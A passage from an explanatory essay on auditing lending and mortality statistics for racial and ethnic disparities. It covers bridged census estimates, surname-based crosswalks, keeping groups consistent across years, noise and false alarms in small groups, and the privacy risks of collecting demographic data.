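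A mistake in these probabilities matters most for a small group with many multiracial members. In 2000, about 2.5 million people ticked only American Indian or Alaska Native, and 1.6 million ticked it with another race. Suppose the model assigned 20% of the 1.6 million to the American Indian total when the true figure was 30%. It would put the population at 2.82 million instead of 2.98 million, which would make the calculated death rate about 6% too high. About 34.7 million people ticked only black and 1.8 million ticked it with another race, so the same ten-point error would change the death rate for black Americans by only about 0.5%.

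Survey respondents usually chose their own race, whereas a funeral director fills it in on a death certificate, normally after asking the family. The model could therefore be right about the survey and still be wrong about the certificates.

Bridged estimates are designed for totals, and applying such a crosswalk to individuals can hide the gap an auditor is looking for. Suppose the lender's auditor has no new labels and picks 50 of the 1,000 white applicants at random to represent the Middle Eastern group. On average, 59% of each group will have loans, so the 20-point gap will not appear.

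A crosswalk that uses surnames would do better. If 30 of the 50 applicants it selects are Middle Eastern, 24 of the 50 (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 20), or 48%, will have loans. The rate among the other 950 is 59.6%, so the auditor would see a gap of about 12 points. Dual-coded data for even a sample of applicants would let the auditor estimate how often the crosswalk is wrong and correct for it.

### Comparison over time, small groups and privacy

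Auditors have good reason to keep the same groups from year to year. If the approval gap between black and white applicants grows from 7 points to 8, the lender may have become less fair, or the auditor may have moved Middle Eastern applicants out of the white group, which raises the white approval rate from 59% to 60%. Reporting results for both the old and new groups for a few years would show which happened. Where new categories fall entirely within an old one, as in the loan example, the auditor can also add them together to continue the old series. This would be only approximate for the 2024 standard, because combining the questions on race and Hispanic origin changes how people answer.

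Small groups give noisy results. With 50 Middle Eastern applicants, the margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 14 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 6 to 34 points. With only 10 applicants, the margin would be about 30 points, and the auditor could not rule out equal treatment. Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If a lender treats 20 groups equally and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the auditor has a 64% chance of getting at least one.

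An auditor can reduce false alarms by treating the first result as a lead and testing it on new applicants. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, adds that auditors do not have to examine every possible group and should use their knowledge of the setting and the audit's purpose to narrow the list. This advice is sensible for a known form of discrimination, but it would not help with a group that nobody has thought of, so searching without labels is still worth the false alarms.

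The privacy objection is harder to answer. A file that lists 50 Middle Eastern applicants by town and occupation may identify some of them, and a government or a thief could misuse it. Bogen warns that careless collection of demographic data can increase surveillance of vulnerable communities and lead to human rights abuses. The safeguards she lists include publishing only combined figures, adding random noise to them, keeping the data with a separate team, and deleting it after use. Noise protects people best when it is large relative to the group's size, so it will tend to hide gaps in the smallest groups first.

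Searching for features without labels avoids collecting ethnic data, but people can still misuse the features found. An auditor could use a feature that picks out people with Lebanese names to find discrimination against them, but someone else could use it to discriminate. Nguyen and Tan note that people could use their race subspace to manipulate decisions as well as to correct them. Tests on invented applications don't risk any real applicant's privacy, but they can cover only the groups whose names or other clues the auditor thought to include.
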